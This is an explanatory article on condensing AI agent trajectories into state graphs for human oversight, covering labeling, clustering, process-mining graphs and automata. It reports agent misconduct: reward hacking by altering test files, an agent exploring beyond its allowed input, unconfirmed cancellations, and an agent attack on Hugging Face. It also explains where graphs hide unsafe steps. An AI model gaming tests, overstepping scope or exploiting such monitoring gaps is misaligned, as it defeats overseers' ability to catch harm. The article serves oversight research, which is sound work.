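# Summarizing language model agent trajectories into state graphs for human oversight

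## Agent trajectories, state graphs and the reviewer's task

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. The software around the model records each step. A state graph condenses the records of one or more runs into a diagram. To make one, an analyst sorts the steps into a small number of kinds, draws each kind as a node, and draws an arrow from one node to another wherever a step of the first kind led to a step of the second. Each arrow is labeled with the number of times this happened. Such graphs appeal to people who oversee agents because the records have grown too long to read.

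### What a run records

A trajectory, which many engineers call a "trace", is the full record of one agent run, in order. For example, a trajectory might log an agent's attempt to fix one bug, from the user's request to the final answer. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, a trajectory can include instructions, search queries and the documents they returned, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations, messages between agents, intermediate claims and the final response.

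A step is one entry in the trajectory, usually an action with the result it produced. For example, the agent runs a project's tests and gets a message that two failed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) more formally defines a trajectory as an ordered sequence τ = (s₁, …, s_T), where each step s_t = (θ_t, a_t, o_t) combines a thought, an action and the observation the environment returned.

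This detail matters to a reviewer because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a correct final answer does not show which evidence supported it, whether the tool calls were justified or where an error began. However, their survey found little reporting of tamper-evident traces, and a graph drawn from a faulty record will have the same faults.

### How long runs have become

Most runs are still short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops. The growth is in the longest turns, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

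Records are longer on benchmarks, which give agents harder work than the typical user does. The 2,518 trajectories in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* average 28 steps on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and 33 on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, with some runs reaching 200. On the much longer tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 17 agents averaged 239 episodes, or rounds of interaction, and 88.9 minutes a run. The time limit was 90 minutes, so it probably cut many of those runs short. Outside benchmarks, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that act over hours, days or even weeks.

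At the upper end, Anthropic had dozens of agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They produced about six billion output tokens (the word fragments in which language models write), or 4.5 billion words at three quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 150 years to read it all. Mathematical code is slower to read than that, so the real figure would be higher.

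Short runs cause the same problem when there are many of them. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report on a system for analysing agent logs, examines a corpus in which four models judged warnings from a code-scanning tool. The corpus contains 10,515 runs averaging about eight steps each, for a total of 87,140 steps. At one minute per step, a reviewer would need 36 forty-hour weeks to read them all.

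Investigators have already met this limit in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and six days on site. They spent roughly $400,000 in API credits and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and the investigators did not realise it for some time, so even when a model does the reading, someone has to check its work.

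Length is also a poor guide to where a reviewer should look. The running example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) is a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of those actions, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything in the outside world. According to the same paper, repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long record may consist largely of retries.

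### From a log to a graph

Suppose a company gives a coding agent 1,000 bugs to fix, and every run follows one of four sequences. A real log would be much messier.

| Runs | Steps in order |
|---:|---|
| 600 | read, edit, test, submit |
| 300 | read, edit, test, edit, test, submit |
| 97 | read, edit, submit |
| 3 | read, edit, alter the test file so that it passes, test, submit |

Each entry in the right-hand column is an activity label, a short name that lets an analyst count similar steps from different runs together. For example, two runs may start their tests with different commands, but both steps get the label "test". A collection of runs written as sequences of labels is an event log, and the table is an event log condensed into four rows. The term "event log" comes from process mining, a field that reconstructs how work moves through an organisation from the records its software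 keeps.

A state is a node that represents all the steps or situations the analyst treats as the same. In the simplest graph, each label is one state, so "test" is a single node whether the agent was testing for the first or second time. A transition is an edge from one state to the next, recorded with the number of times it occurred. For example, the transition from "read" to "edit" occurs once in each of the 1,000 runs. Support is the number of runs that contain a state or transition, or the number of times it occurs across all runs. "Test" has a support of 903 runs, or 1,203 occurrences, because 300 of those runs include two tests. Altering the test file has a support of three.

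Steps in real trajectories are not labeled, so somebody can write rules to label them ("any step that calls the search tool is a search"), or a program can find the groups itself. The program usually starts by computing an embedding for each step, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. "Run the unit tests" and "check whether the test suite passes" would get similar lists, while "send the invoice" would get a very different one. Clustering then groups steps with similar lists, so several hundred phrasings of "run the tests" might end up in one group. Dar does this with k-means, a standard clustering method, and has a language model name each group from a small sample of its steps. Dar notes that once every step belongs to a group, an analyst can treat the trajectories as the output of a state machine and apply process mining tools to them.

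The three runs in the bottom row show why reviewing the runs matters. Their tests pass, so a scorer that checks only the result counts them as successes. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means passing a test or earning a score in a way that defeats its purpose. Carefully reading a random sample would probably miss these runs too, because a sample of 50 of the 1,000 runs has an 86% chance of including none of the three.

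### What the reviewer is looking for

People come to a pile of trajectories with different questions, and a graph that answers one of them well may be useless for another.

Some people want to know what their agents usually do. In the corpus of code-scanner warnings, Dar found that Gemini 3 Pro tended to loop between locating code and reading code other than the flagged location, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 often consulted a tool for vulnerability patterns just before reaching a verdict. A summary suits this question because it can leave out a great deal and still describe most runs correctly.

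Others want to learn why runs fail. Dar describes a cluster of steps from production runs in which the agent assumed that a tool was installed, tried it repeatedly, and gave up on that line of work. In any single run this looked like a fault in the model, but the pattern across many runs pointed to a gap in how the engineers had configured the environment. An analyst studying failures often also knows the outcome of each run, and can compare the runs that succeeded with those that did not.

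A reviewer looking for unsafe acts has a harder task. There may be no outcome to sort runs by, and only one or a few cases to find. An unsafe act may also span several steps. OpenAI observed that each step of a long run can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved.

### Failed, unusual and unsafe runs

Unsafe, failed and unusual runs are different sets, so a reviewer who looks for unsafe runs only among the failed or unusual ones will miss some. A run fails when the agent does not accomplish its task. It is unusual when few other runs resemble it. It is unsafe when the agent does something harmful or crosses a boundary it was supposed to respect, whether or not it accomplishes the task.

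A run can easily belong to one set and neither of the others. Suppose one of the 600 runs in the fictional log that read, edit, test and submit produces a fix that is wrong in a case the tests do not cover. That run has failed, but it followed the most common path and harmed nobody. Dar gives real examples of runs that are only unusual. The runs that were least probable given each agent's usual behavior read test files, templates and configuration, and most of them ended in a correct verdict that the flagged code was not production code. Dar concludes that outliers are "not failures in themselves", though they show an analyst where to read.

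The same report describes an agent that was told to investigate only one designated input but explored beyond it in many separate runs, all of which counted as successful by task completion. Dar's users noticed the pattern only because a cluster had grouped the out-of-scope steps together. This is an anecdote from the system's developer, with no count of how many such patterns the clusters missed, but it shows that an agent can break a rule routinely.

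Two benchmarks measure the difference between failing a task and acting unsafely. *ShellBench* (2026) tested combinations of models and harnesses (the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools) on everyday tasks. Of 84,600 attempts, 14,430 (17.1%) failed at least one safety criterion. The rate was lower among the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion, where 4,560 (11.2%) failed, than among the rest, where 22.6% did. Even so, a reviewer who read only the incorrect attempts would have missed almost a third of the safety failures. Not every failure to meet a safety criterion amounts to harm. On one task, 646 of 846 attempts failed a criterion that the proposed plan must account for a school pickup, and an answer could fail it simply by leaving the pickup out.

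In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks that agents encounter while working with a user's files and tools, finishing a task was poor evidence that a run was safe. Of 4,461 unsafe runs, 4,344 (97.38%) still finished their task. Of the completed runs, 70.65% were unsafe, so a search for outliers would have found mostly safe behaviour. The benchmark deliberately exposes agents to risks, so its rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. In the traffic that Anthropic studied, by contrast, most actions were low-risk and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, though the company warned that these averages could obscure riskier deployments. Unsafe behaviour can therefore be common or very rare depending on the setting, and the reviewer usually does not know in advance which to expect.

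### The argument for state graphs

The case for using state graphs to find unsafe behaviour rests on three premises:

1. The states keep the distinctions that matter for safety.
2. The graph keeps rare events visible.
3. The reviewer notices those events and acts correctly.

If all three conditions hold, the reviewer finds the unsafe runs. Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. The chance of catching any given unsafe run through the graph is the chance that the states preserve what was wrong with it, times the chance that the problem is then visible in the drawing, times the chance that the reviewer then responds properly. If each chance is 0.8, a number chosen only for illustration, the result is 0.512, or about half.

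In the fictional log, the first premise depends on the labels. Altering the test file is a kind of edit, and an analyst who labels it "edit" merges it with more than a thousand harmless steps. The second depends on how the software draws the graph, since many tools can hide states with low support to keep the graph readable. For the third, noticing the change to the test file is not enough, because developers often change tests for legitimate reasons, such as correcting a mistake in the test. Someone has to open the three runs and work out what the agent was doing.

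How much each premise matters depends on the purpose. The second is unnecessary for a manager who wants to know what agents usually do. Where unsafe conduct is the norm, as in *AgentS4D*, the second premise holds almost automatically, because the breach is one of the thickest arrows in the graph. The difficulty moves to the other two premises, since the reviewer has to recognise the breach even though it looks like the normal way of working.

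Dar doesn't expect reviewers to rely on the graph alone, and pairs the clusters with text search over every step. A search for changes to test files would find the three runs without the graph, along with any legitimate changes other agents had made. But a reviewer would have to think of that search first. The graph is most valuable for finding conduct that nobody thought to search for, and in those cases a reviewer is also least likely to have another method in place if one of the premises is false.

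## What counts as a state: labels, clusters and granularity

To build a state graph, an analyst has to decide when two steps count as the same state. Merging steps that differ in an important respect hides the difference, while separating steps that are alike splits one behaviour across several nodes and makes it look rarer than it is. The five main ways to decide are comparing tool names or commands, matching the state of the environment exactly, measuring the similarity of embeddings, clustering, and having a language model write a set of labels.

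### Rules and exact matches

The simplest method is to write rules. An analyst lists patterns, such as "any command containing 'pytest' is a test", and a program gives each step the label of the first pattern it matches. Patterns can refer to the tool, its arguments, an error message or the agent's own words. Rules take almost no compute to run, so an analyst who changes one can easily relabel everything. Steps that match no pattern stay unlabeled. Dar used rules alone to sort the corpus of code-scanner warnings into 29 behaviours. The rules split the steps by tool, then by what the agent said it was doing, what kind of file it was looking at, and how it justified its verdict.

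Rules fail when similar words carry different meanings. Dar gives the example of a pattern for "input is sanitized", meaning that a program makes a user's input harmless before using it. The pattern also matches a remark that a sanitizing function stops only one kind of attack, so it merges a step in which the agent found adequate protection with one in which it found a gap. A rule based only on the tool's name merges even more steps. For example, reading a source file and reading a password file both become "read file".

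Exact matching compares the state of the environment, such as the web page in front of the agent. *Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses it in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding successful runs. The paper's method, GRAFT, compares the actions that different runs took from the same state. To find shared states, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint of a text) for each state and merges states with the same hash. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online store, more than 60% of steps shared a state with at least one other step. Building the graph and calculating values from it took 0.43% of the training time. A small model trained with GRAFT completed 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% for a standard method that does not merge states, though GRAFT also changes other parts of the training.

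Exact matching works well there because both environments represent each state as a fixed string. On the open web it would often split states that should be the same, since two copies of a page that differ only in the time shown at the top would become two states. It can also merge states that should be separate, such as when two agents see identical checkout pages but only one has permission to buy.

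### Similarity and clustering

Some environments don't supply fixed strings. For a set of questions that agents answer by searching, Yao and colleagues merge two states when the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.9. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *TopoCurate* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, sets thresholds of about 0.95 for tool calls and 0.90 for their results. This approach requires computing one embedding per step and comparing the embeddings.

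A high threshold still merges some steps that should be separate. "Cancel order 123" and "cancel order 132" are nearly the same text, so their embeddings would probably be very close. If the customer asked to cancel only order 123, the second step is a serious mistake.

Under a similarity threshold, step A can count as similar to step B, and B to C, without A counting as similar to C. If A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees, and so do B and C, then A and C could be 52 degrees apart, a similarity of only 0.62. A program that adds a step to a state whenever the step resembles any member could therefore group steps with little in common. *STAPO* (2026), another reinforcement learning method, instead assigns each step to exactly one "anchor" state, either by exact match or by greatest similarity. The result can then depend on which states serve as anchors.

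Clustering groups all the steps at once. In k-means, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program places k centres among the embeddings. It assigns each step to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its steps, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Every step ends up in a cluster, however badly it fits. Dar rates the cost per step as low, and an analyst can change the clusters without recomputing the embeddings.

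Clusters may not match the distinction the analyst had in mind. When Dar ran k-means on the steps of each tool, the clusters reflected what the code was about, such as web forms or database queries, rather than what the agent was doing. Such clusters would separate two agents that both check whether user input is sanitized if one does so in a web form and the other in a database query. Grouping by subject is useful for some questions, however. When runs were grouped by the subject of their final step, all four agents had judged only about a quarter of the warnings about network encryption correctly, and had done about as badly on one group of warnings about web-page code. They were almost always right about third-party and non-production code. Sorting the same steps by behaviour would not have separated these subjects.

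HDBSCAN, another clustering method, finds dense groups of embeddings without needing the number of groups in advance. It leaves steps in sparse regions unassigned. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) apply it to up to 50 runs of a single task, joining the embedding of each action to the embedding of its result. They require at least five steps to form a cluster and put all the unassigned steps into one extra state, though these steps may have nothing else in common. With this five-step minimum, the three steps that alter a test file in the fictional log could not form their own state.

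HDBSCAN can leave most of the data unassigned. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used it to cluster sentences from a model's reasoning by the model's internal activations. It left 77.1% of the sentences unassigned, so the main analysis used k-means with 12 clusters. Tool calls are more repetitive than reasoning sentences, so they might cluster better. *SARL* (2026), which groups the steps of a model's reasoning to train it, uses k-means for mathematics, where solutions are fairly regular, and HDBSCAN for more varied open-ended prompts.

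For a reviewer looking for unsafe behaviour, the main difference between k-means and HDBSCAN is how they handle unusual steps. K-means spreads them among clusters of ordinary steps, while HDBSCAN can set them aside as noise, which helps only if there are few enough for the reviewer to read.

### Labels written by a language model

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the labels. Its system, AgentEval, tests customer-service agents that it can observe only through chat. After AgentEval holds several conversations with an agent, a language model reads all of them, writes a shared vocabulary of activities, and labels each of the agent's replies with one activity. "What is your reservation code?" and "Please provide the confirmation number" get the same label even though they share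 almost no words. Lin and colleagues call such replies "surface variants" of one activity, and AgentEval merges them into one node.

This is the most expensive way to label a step, and the model has to reread the steps after any change to the categories. AgentEval avoids the problem by using few conversations, so building the graph did not noticeably raise the cost of testing. For three of the four agents, it held 12 conversations of up to six turns each, or at most 72 replies per agent. The resulting graphs averaged 30.0 to 42.8 activities, so a typical activity stood for only about two replies. That level of detail suits a tester who wants to try something at every point in a conversation, but it hardly condenses the record. With thousands of runs, a model would probably have to create its list of activities from a sample, or create a separate list for each batch and risk giving one activity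 two names.

Labels of this kind can also merge a correct reply with a wrong one. In one test, a retail agent told the customer that the price difference between two kettles was $7.01, when it was $8.01. A label such as "state the price difference" would cover both figures.

Dar is experimenting with a cheaper option, a decision model that chooses from a list of defined categories or "none of these" without writing any text. It can separate "the input is sanitized" from "the input is only partly sanitized", which a keyword rule would merge. In one trial it checked 11,760 steps for mistakes in under five minutes. Dar has not yet tested this kind of labeling across the whole system.

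### The action and the situation

An analyst can use any of these methods to label an action or the situation in which the agent took it. "Cancel a booking" describes an action. A label for the situation also includes what information the agent has and what it has already done, such as whether it has checked the rules and whether the customer has confirmed.

Whether a step is safe can depend on the situation as well as the action. In one of Lin and colleagues' conversations, an airline agent looked up a reservation, found that the customer was allowed to cancel it, and asked whether to go ahead, cancelling only after the answer was yes. In another, a tester asked to cancel an $8,872 booking and the agent did so at once, without asking for confirmation. The command is the same in both cases, so a graph of actions puts both steps in the state "cancel a booking", while a graph of situations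 would separate them into "cancel, confirmed" and "cancel, not confirmed".

A graph of actions may still show the difference in its arrows, because only one of the cancellations comes just after a request for confirmation. This stops working if other steps come between the request and the cancellation. Suppose one agent asks for confirmation, looks up the refund policy and then cancels, while another looks up the policy and cancels without asking. In both cases, the arrow into "cancel" comes from the policy lookup.

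AgentEval uses its graph to look for missing checks of this kind. For each node, a language model writes tests that disturb the conversation at that point, for example by requesting an action before its usual prerequisite. With at most 50 tests per agent, the system covered an average of 38.8 to 46.0 distinct boundaries, which are points where the agent should check something before continuing. A model that had the same conversations but no graph covered 0.6 to 9.6 fewer.

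The evidence that the graph helps find more faults is weaker. With the graph, people confirmed faults in an average of 8.6 test runs per repetition of the experiment across the four agents, compared with 6.4 without it and 7.8 when the system chose points in the conversations at random. Results varied considerably between repetitions, so the graph's small lead over random choice could easily be due to chance.

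A state can reflect the situation by including the result of the action. In *TopoCurate*, the same command to change a customer's order leads to one state if it succeeds and another if the system replies that the user must confirm first. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) includes more of the situation by defining a state as a combination of facts. In its example of a phone company's support agent, the facts include what the customer has reported and which checks the agent has made. Simple rules extract these facts from each message and discard the wording.

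The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which facts matter, and the graph won't show any fact they didn't think to include, such as whether the caller is really the account holder. The number of possible states also grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no facts allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Most may never occur, but those that do divide the same runs among more nodes.

Gill and colleagues measured how well different kinds of states predict whether a run will succeed. States made from actions and results, rather than from the agent's written reasoning, kept much of the relevant information. With the best setting for each of nine combinations of model and benchmark, sequences of these states gave an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random successful run above a random failed one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

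Adding the reasoning lowered the AUROC from 0.916 to 0.852 on one benchmark, for the one model whose reasoning was available. Without clustering, the AUROC barely changed (0.910 against 0.906), so the extra text seems to make the states worse by altering the clusters.

That experiment was about success and failure, and the answer could be different for safety. The agent's reasoning might be the only part of the record that distinguishes a legitimate change to a test from reward hacking.

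### How many states

The number of states determines how much detail a graph can show and how much data supports each part of it. Dar's corpus contains 76,625 moves from one step to the next. Eight behaviours give 64 possible transitions (counting moves from a behaviour to itself), with an average of about 1,200 observations each. Using 29 behaviours gives 841 transitions, averaging 91 observations each, and using 100 would give 10,000, averaging fewer than eight. Since Dar draws a separate graph for each of four agents, the averages for each graph are about a quarter as large. Fewer states give steadier estimates but merge more steps that a reviewer might need to tell apart.

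Researchers choose the number of clusters in different ways. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes TraceToChain, a program that estimates an agent's reliability from its trajectories. It tries a range of numbers and keeps the one with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer steps are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. When *SARL* uses k-means, it sets the number of clusters to roughly the square root of the number of reasoning steps. Dar suggests starting with 8 to 30 clusters, then reading samples from the centre and edges of each, splitting clusters that mix activities and merging near-duplicates. *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same general method to robots, lets users choose the number based on how much detail they want.

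Of these approaches, only reading the samples could reveal that a cluster mixes safe and unsafe steps. A silhouette score measures how compact and well separated the clusters are, so it can be high even when one cluster contains both permitted and forbidden actions.

Dar's graphs with eight behaviours were detailed enough to show differences in style between the four agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, tended to follow one attempt to recover from an error with another, and often reached its verdict immediately after reading the flagged code. The graphs with 29 behaviours also color each behaviour and transition by the accuracy of the runs that passed through it, so a reader can see where runs with wrong verdicts tended to go. To leave out most rare transitions, the smaller graphs show only transitions with a probability of at least 0.15, while the larger ones show only transitions seen at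 least 80 times, plus the strongest route into and out of each behaviour.

Dar also tested how much information a graph loses by showing only transitions between consecutive behaviours. On runs not used to build the graphs, the uncertainty about the next behaviour was about 4.2 bits per step, equivalent to choosing among 18 equally likely options. Knowing the current behaviour reduced it to 3.3 bits, or about ten options. Also knowing the previous behaviour reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits. Dar concludes that the loss is small at this level of detail.

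This is good evidence for using simple graphs to describe what agents usually do, but much weaker evidence about rare steps, because the result is an average. If the earlier history removed all 3.3 bits of uncertainty at one step in 1,000, the average would improve by only 0.0033 bits, well within the 0.02 that Dar treats as negligible. Dar's agents also only read and searched code, so the corpus has no equivalent of a customer whose confirmation makes a later action acceptable.

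*Measuring the Unmeasurable* includes a formal test of the same question. TraceToChain fits one model in which the next state depends only on the current state, and a second in which it also depends on the previous one. It then calculates

Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability each model gives to the data and k is the number of values it has to estimate. If Δ is positive, the program keeps the simpler model.

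The penalty for extra values becomes very large when there are many states. Ignoring the ends of runs, 29 states require 29 × 28 = 812 values in the simpler model and 29² × 28 = 23,548 in the larger one. The larger model scores better only if it raises the log-probability by more than 22,736, so a graph can pass this test even though the history matters at a few important steps. The program's evaluation used controlled, simulated traces, and tests on real SWE-bench trajectories remain future work.

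### When the labels miss the problem

Adding more states will not help if the labels do not describe what went wrong. Dar compared how often each behaviour occurred in different runs. Runs by two different models on the same warning had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.29 for runs by one model on two different warnings. But when two models investigated the same warning, their runs were only 0.022 less similar if they reached opposite verdicts than if they agreed.

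In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three configuration files in the same order and looked up the same vulnerability pattern. One then reported a vulnerability, while the other called it a false alarm. Their paths through a behaviour graph would be almost identical up to the verdict. Dar concludes that the agents' errors came from their judgment, not from how they investigated.

Dar acknowledges limits in Taxi's categories. Steps often contain long blocks of code that have little to do with the behaviour an analyst wants to group, and good clustering settings are hard to find. An agent that inspects and revises the clusters improves them substantially but can still miss subtle differences. Taxi also still needs extra work to handle multi-agent systems. The report gives no figure for how often a person would agree with the category assigned to a step.

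Categories can also go out of date as agents change. Taxi sorts new runs into the existing categories, which Dar warns can force "a stale lens on new data". K-means assigns every new step to the existing cluster with the nearest centre. If an agent began sending files to an outside server, those steps might join a cluster such as "upload test results", and the graph would show only a slightly larger node. Rules leave unmatched steps unassigned, so an analyst could notice their number growing. Taxi lets analysts apply a new set of categories to old runs, but they first have to realise that the old set no longer fits.

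## What counts as a transition: directly-follows graphs and mined automata

Once every step has a label, the analyst has to decide which steps to connect. The usual choice is to connect each step to the next, an approach that, like the event log, comes from process mining. *A practitioner's guide to process mining* (van der Aalst, 2019) gives the example of a company buying goods. Its software records an order number, an activity and a time whenever someone creates an order, approves it, receives the goods or pays the invoice. A process mining program groups the records by order, sorts them by time and draws the routes the orders took. An analyst can then look for orders that broke the rules, such as those the company paid for before approving them. With agents, each run takes the place of an order.

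### Building the graph

The simplest of these diagrams is the directly-follows graph, in which an arrow from A to B means B came immediately after A in at least one run. In *Foundations of Process Discovery*, van der Aalst builds one by adding an artificial start and end to every run and counting how often each pair of neighbouring steps occurs.

Each of the 600 simplest runs in the fictional log adds one to the counts for start→read, read→edit, edit→test, test→submit and submit→end. The 300 runs that test twice each add two to the count for edit→test, bringing its total to 600 + 2 × 300 = 1,200. Dividing a transition's count by the number of times its first step occurred gives its probability.

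| Transition | Count | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| start→read | 1,000 | 100% |
| read→edit | 1,000 | 100% |
| edit→test | 1,200 | 92.3% |
| edit→submit | 97 | 7.5% |
| edit→alter test | 3 | 0.23% |
| alter test→test | 3 | 100% |
| test→submit | 903 | 75.1% |
| test→edit | 300 | 24.9% |
| submit→end | 1,000 | 100% |

The agents altered the test file in 3 of 1,000 runs (0.3%), but the transition from "edit" has a probability of 3/1,300 (0.23%) because "edit" occurs 1,300 times in those runs.

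The graph records the counts but not which runs they came from. In the fictional log, 300 runs went back to editing once each. If only 100 runs had gone back, three times each, and 800 had passed the first test, the graph would be identical. A reviewer could not tell from it whether many runs had gone back once or a few had gone back repeatedly.

Van der Aalst describes the directly-follows graph as a first-order Markov model, in which the next step depends only on the current one. The graph therefore allows some routes that no run took. For example, it allows an agent to read, edit, test, edit again and submit without retesting. Multiplying the probabilities along that route gives about 17 runs in 1,000, but the log contains none.

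### Loops that no run took

Steps that can happen in either order cause a more visible error. Suppose an agent has to read a bug report and the source code before editing. In 500 runs it reads the report first, and in the other 500 it reads the code first. The graph has an arrow from "read report" to "read code" and another back, each with a count of 500. These arrows form a loop, although each run reads the report and the code only once.

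The probabilities are misleading too. Half of the transitions out of each reading step lead to the other reading step, and half lead to "edit". A reviewer who took these probabilities literally would conclude that half of the runs edited after reading only one document and that a quarter reread a document, but no run did either.

Van der Aalst shows how quickly such loops accumulate. In a simulation of 10,000 cases with only seven activities, some of which could happen in any order, the cases followed 1,159 different sequences. The resulting graph connected almost every activity to every other. It included a loop between paying and confirming the request, although neither happened more than once in any case. Van der Aalst remarks that the paper could have been titled "Directly-Follows Graphs (DFGs) considered harmful", and also warns that when software hides infrequent activities, the counts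 on the remaining arrows can be wrong.

Other kinds of diagram can express "do both, in either order". In a Petri net, for example, the run would start with one token in front of "read report" and another in front of "read code". Each reading step uses up its token and produces a new one, and "edit" can begin only when both new tokens are there. The agent can then read the documents in either order but cannot skip one or read one twice. In van der Aalst's simulation, three standard process mining methods recovered the true process exactly.

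Another option is to change what counts as a transition. *LLMs that Understand Processes* (Pyrih, Rebmann and van der Aa, 2025) defines an "eventually-follows" relation, which connects a step to every later step in the same run. In the example above, it would link both reading steps to "edit" in all 1,000 runs, so an analyst could see that no agent had skipped one. It would also link a customer's confirmation to a cancellation even if the agent had looked up the refund policy in between. But a run of 50 steps has 49 pairs of neighbours and 1,225 pairs in which one step comes before the other, so the relation is better suited to checking a particular rule than to drawing a readable graph.

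### Fitness, precision and the flower model

Replay fitness measures how well a graph describes a set of runs, as the share of their steps that follow its arrows. Suppose a new run goes read, edit, test, read. The fictional graph has arrows for the first three steps but none from "test" to "read", so its fitness on this run is 0.75. The graph has a fitness of 1 on the log it came from, because every pair of neighbouring steps in that log received an arrow.

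A graph can also reach a fitness of 1 by allowing any activity to follow any other. An agent could then submit twice and read the code afterward. Such a graph is called a "flower model" because it can be drawn with a loop for each activity around a central point, like petals. Because it fits every possible log, it doesn't explain the behavior in any of them.

Analysts therefore also measure precision, which is high when a graph allows little beyond what happened. Five labels form 25 ordered pairs, counting a label followed by itself. The fictional graph allows seven of these pairs, and the flower model allows all 25.

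The difficulty of balancing the two measures long predates language model agents. A log records only what agents did, so it contains no examples of impossible runs. In 1967 Mark Gold proved that a learner with only positive examples cannot, in general, identify the rules that produced them, however many examples it is given. The flower model and a list of the observed sequences both fit every example, so a learner needs some further principle to decide which unseen runs to allow.

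In 1972 Alan Biermann and Jerome Feldman proposed one such principle, now known as k-tails. It merges two points in the recorded runs if the same sequences of up to k steps can follow both. In the fictional log, k-tails would merge the point after an agent alters the test file with the point after an agent edits the code a second time, because in both cases the agent then tests and submits. The graph would show the alteration only as a label on an arrow.

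### One state for each label

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) instead treats two points as the same state if the steps just before them had the same label. The method produces a finite automaton, which here means a state graph with a fixed start and at most one arrow per label out of each state.

The first stage builds a prefix tree, in which runs share a branch until their steps differ. The four sequences in the fictional log share "read" and "edit", then split into "test", "submit" and "alter test". The tree has 12 nodes, including the start.

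The second stage merges all nodes that the agent reached by the same activity. Two "edit" nodes become one, as do three "test" nodes and four "submit" nodes, leaving six states. This creates a loop between editing and testing, because the edits before and after the first test are now the same state.

The last stage removes any transition seen exactly once, unless it is the only way out of its state. The fictional log has no such transitions, but if only one agent had altered the test file, the program would remove the arrow from "edit" to "alter test" and leave the "alter test" node in the graph with nothing leading to it.

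The result always has one state per activity plus the start. Every node in the tree except the start has exactly one incoming arrow, which has one label, so grouping the nodes by this label gives one group per label. Cho and colleagues prove this as a theorem and acknowledge that the construction is the classical directly-follows graph.

They tested it on twelve public datasets with a total of 31,870 runs. The agents wrote code, browsed the web, operated computers and phones, served customers or worked in teams. One dataset was a safety benchmark. For each dataset, the researchers built a graph from 80% of the runs and replayed the rest on it. The graphs had between 7 and 43 states and a replay fitness of at least 0.997. Each took at most 110 milliseconds to build.

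The fitness figures are a real result, but the small number of states is not evidence about how the agents behave. The datasets had between 6 and 42 labels, so the theorem alone gives graphs of 7 to 43 states. Random sequences of the same labels would have produced just as many states, although Cho and colleagues attribute the small graphs partly to regularity in the agents' behaviour. Most of the compression happened during labeling. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, the researchers sorted 175 commands into seven categories, then combined these with message types to get 24 labels.

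The same data show how other learners balance fitness against size:

| Method | States | Replay fitness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Merging by last activity | 25 | 0.999 |
| Alergia | 35 | 0.999 |
| k-tails, looking 1 step ahead | 75 | 0.996 |
| k-tails, looking 2 steps ahead | 333 | 0.971 |
| RPNI | 59,510 | 0.646 |
| EDSM | 1 | 1.000 |

RPNI and EDSM need negative examples to work properly, and agent logs contain none. Without them, RPNI merged almost nothing before its two-minute limit, while EDSM merged everything into a single state. The resulting automaton is a flower model, and it had perfect fitness on every dataset.

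Alergia is a fairer comparison because it learns from positive examples alone. It merges states only when the steps that follow them have similar probabilities. Across the datasets, it matched the simpler method's fitness but used up to six times as many states. A smaller graph is easier to read, but some of Alergia's extra states might be useful because they separate situations in which agents later behaved differently.

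The three process mining methods that had recovered van der Aalst's simulated process did much worse on real agents. The Alpha Miner's fitness was only 0.05 to 0.63. The other two fitted the runs well but also allowed far too much behavior that the runs didn't contain, with average precision of 0.45 and 0.25 (1 is best). Petri nets can avoid false loops in principle, but these methods did not produce precise ones from agent logs.

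### What high fitness proves

High fitness proves little when a graph has few labels. Cho and colleagues also relabeled the SWE-agent runs with two labels that recorded only the role of each message's sender, and replay fitness was 1.000. They present this as evidence that the method is robust to the choice of labels, but it also means that fitness doesn't fall when the labels discard nearly everything the agent did. Fitness alone was also no better than chance at distinguishing failed runs from successful ones, although other measurements from the graphs did better.

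Cho and colleagues count every message as a step, so a tool call and its reply are separate steps, even though the agent doesn't choose the reply. In one set of coding runs, tool replies made up 47.2% of all visits to states. These steps are easy to reproduce because a reply nearly always follows a call.

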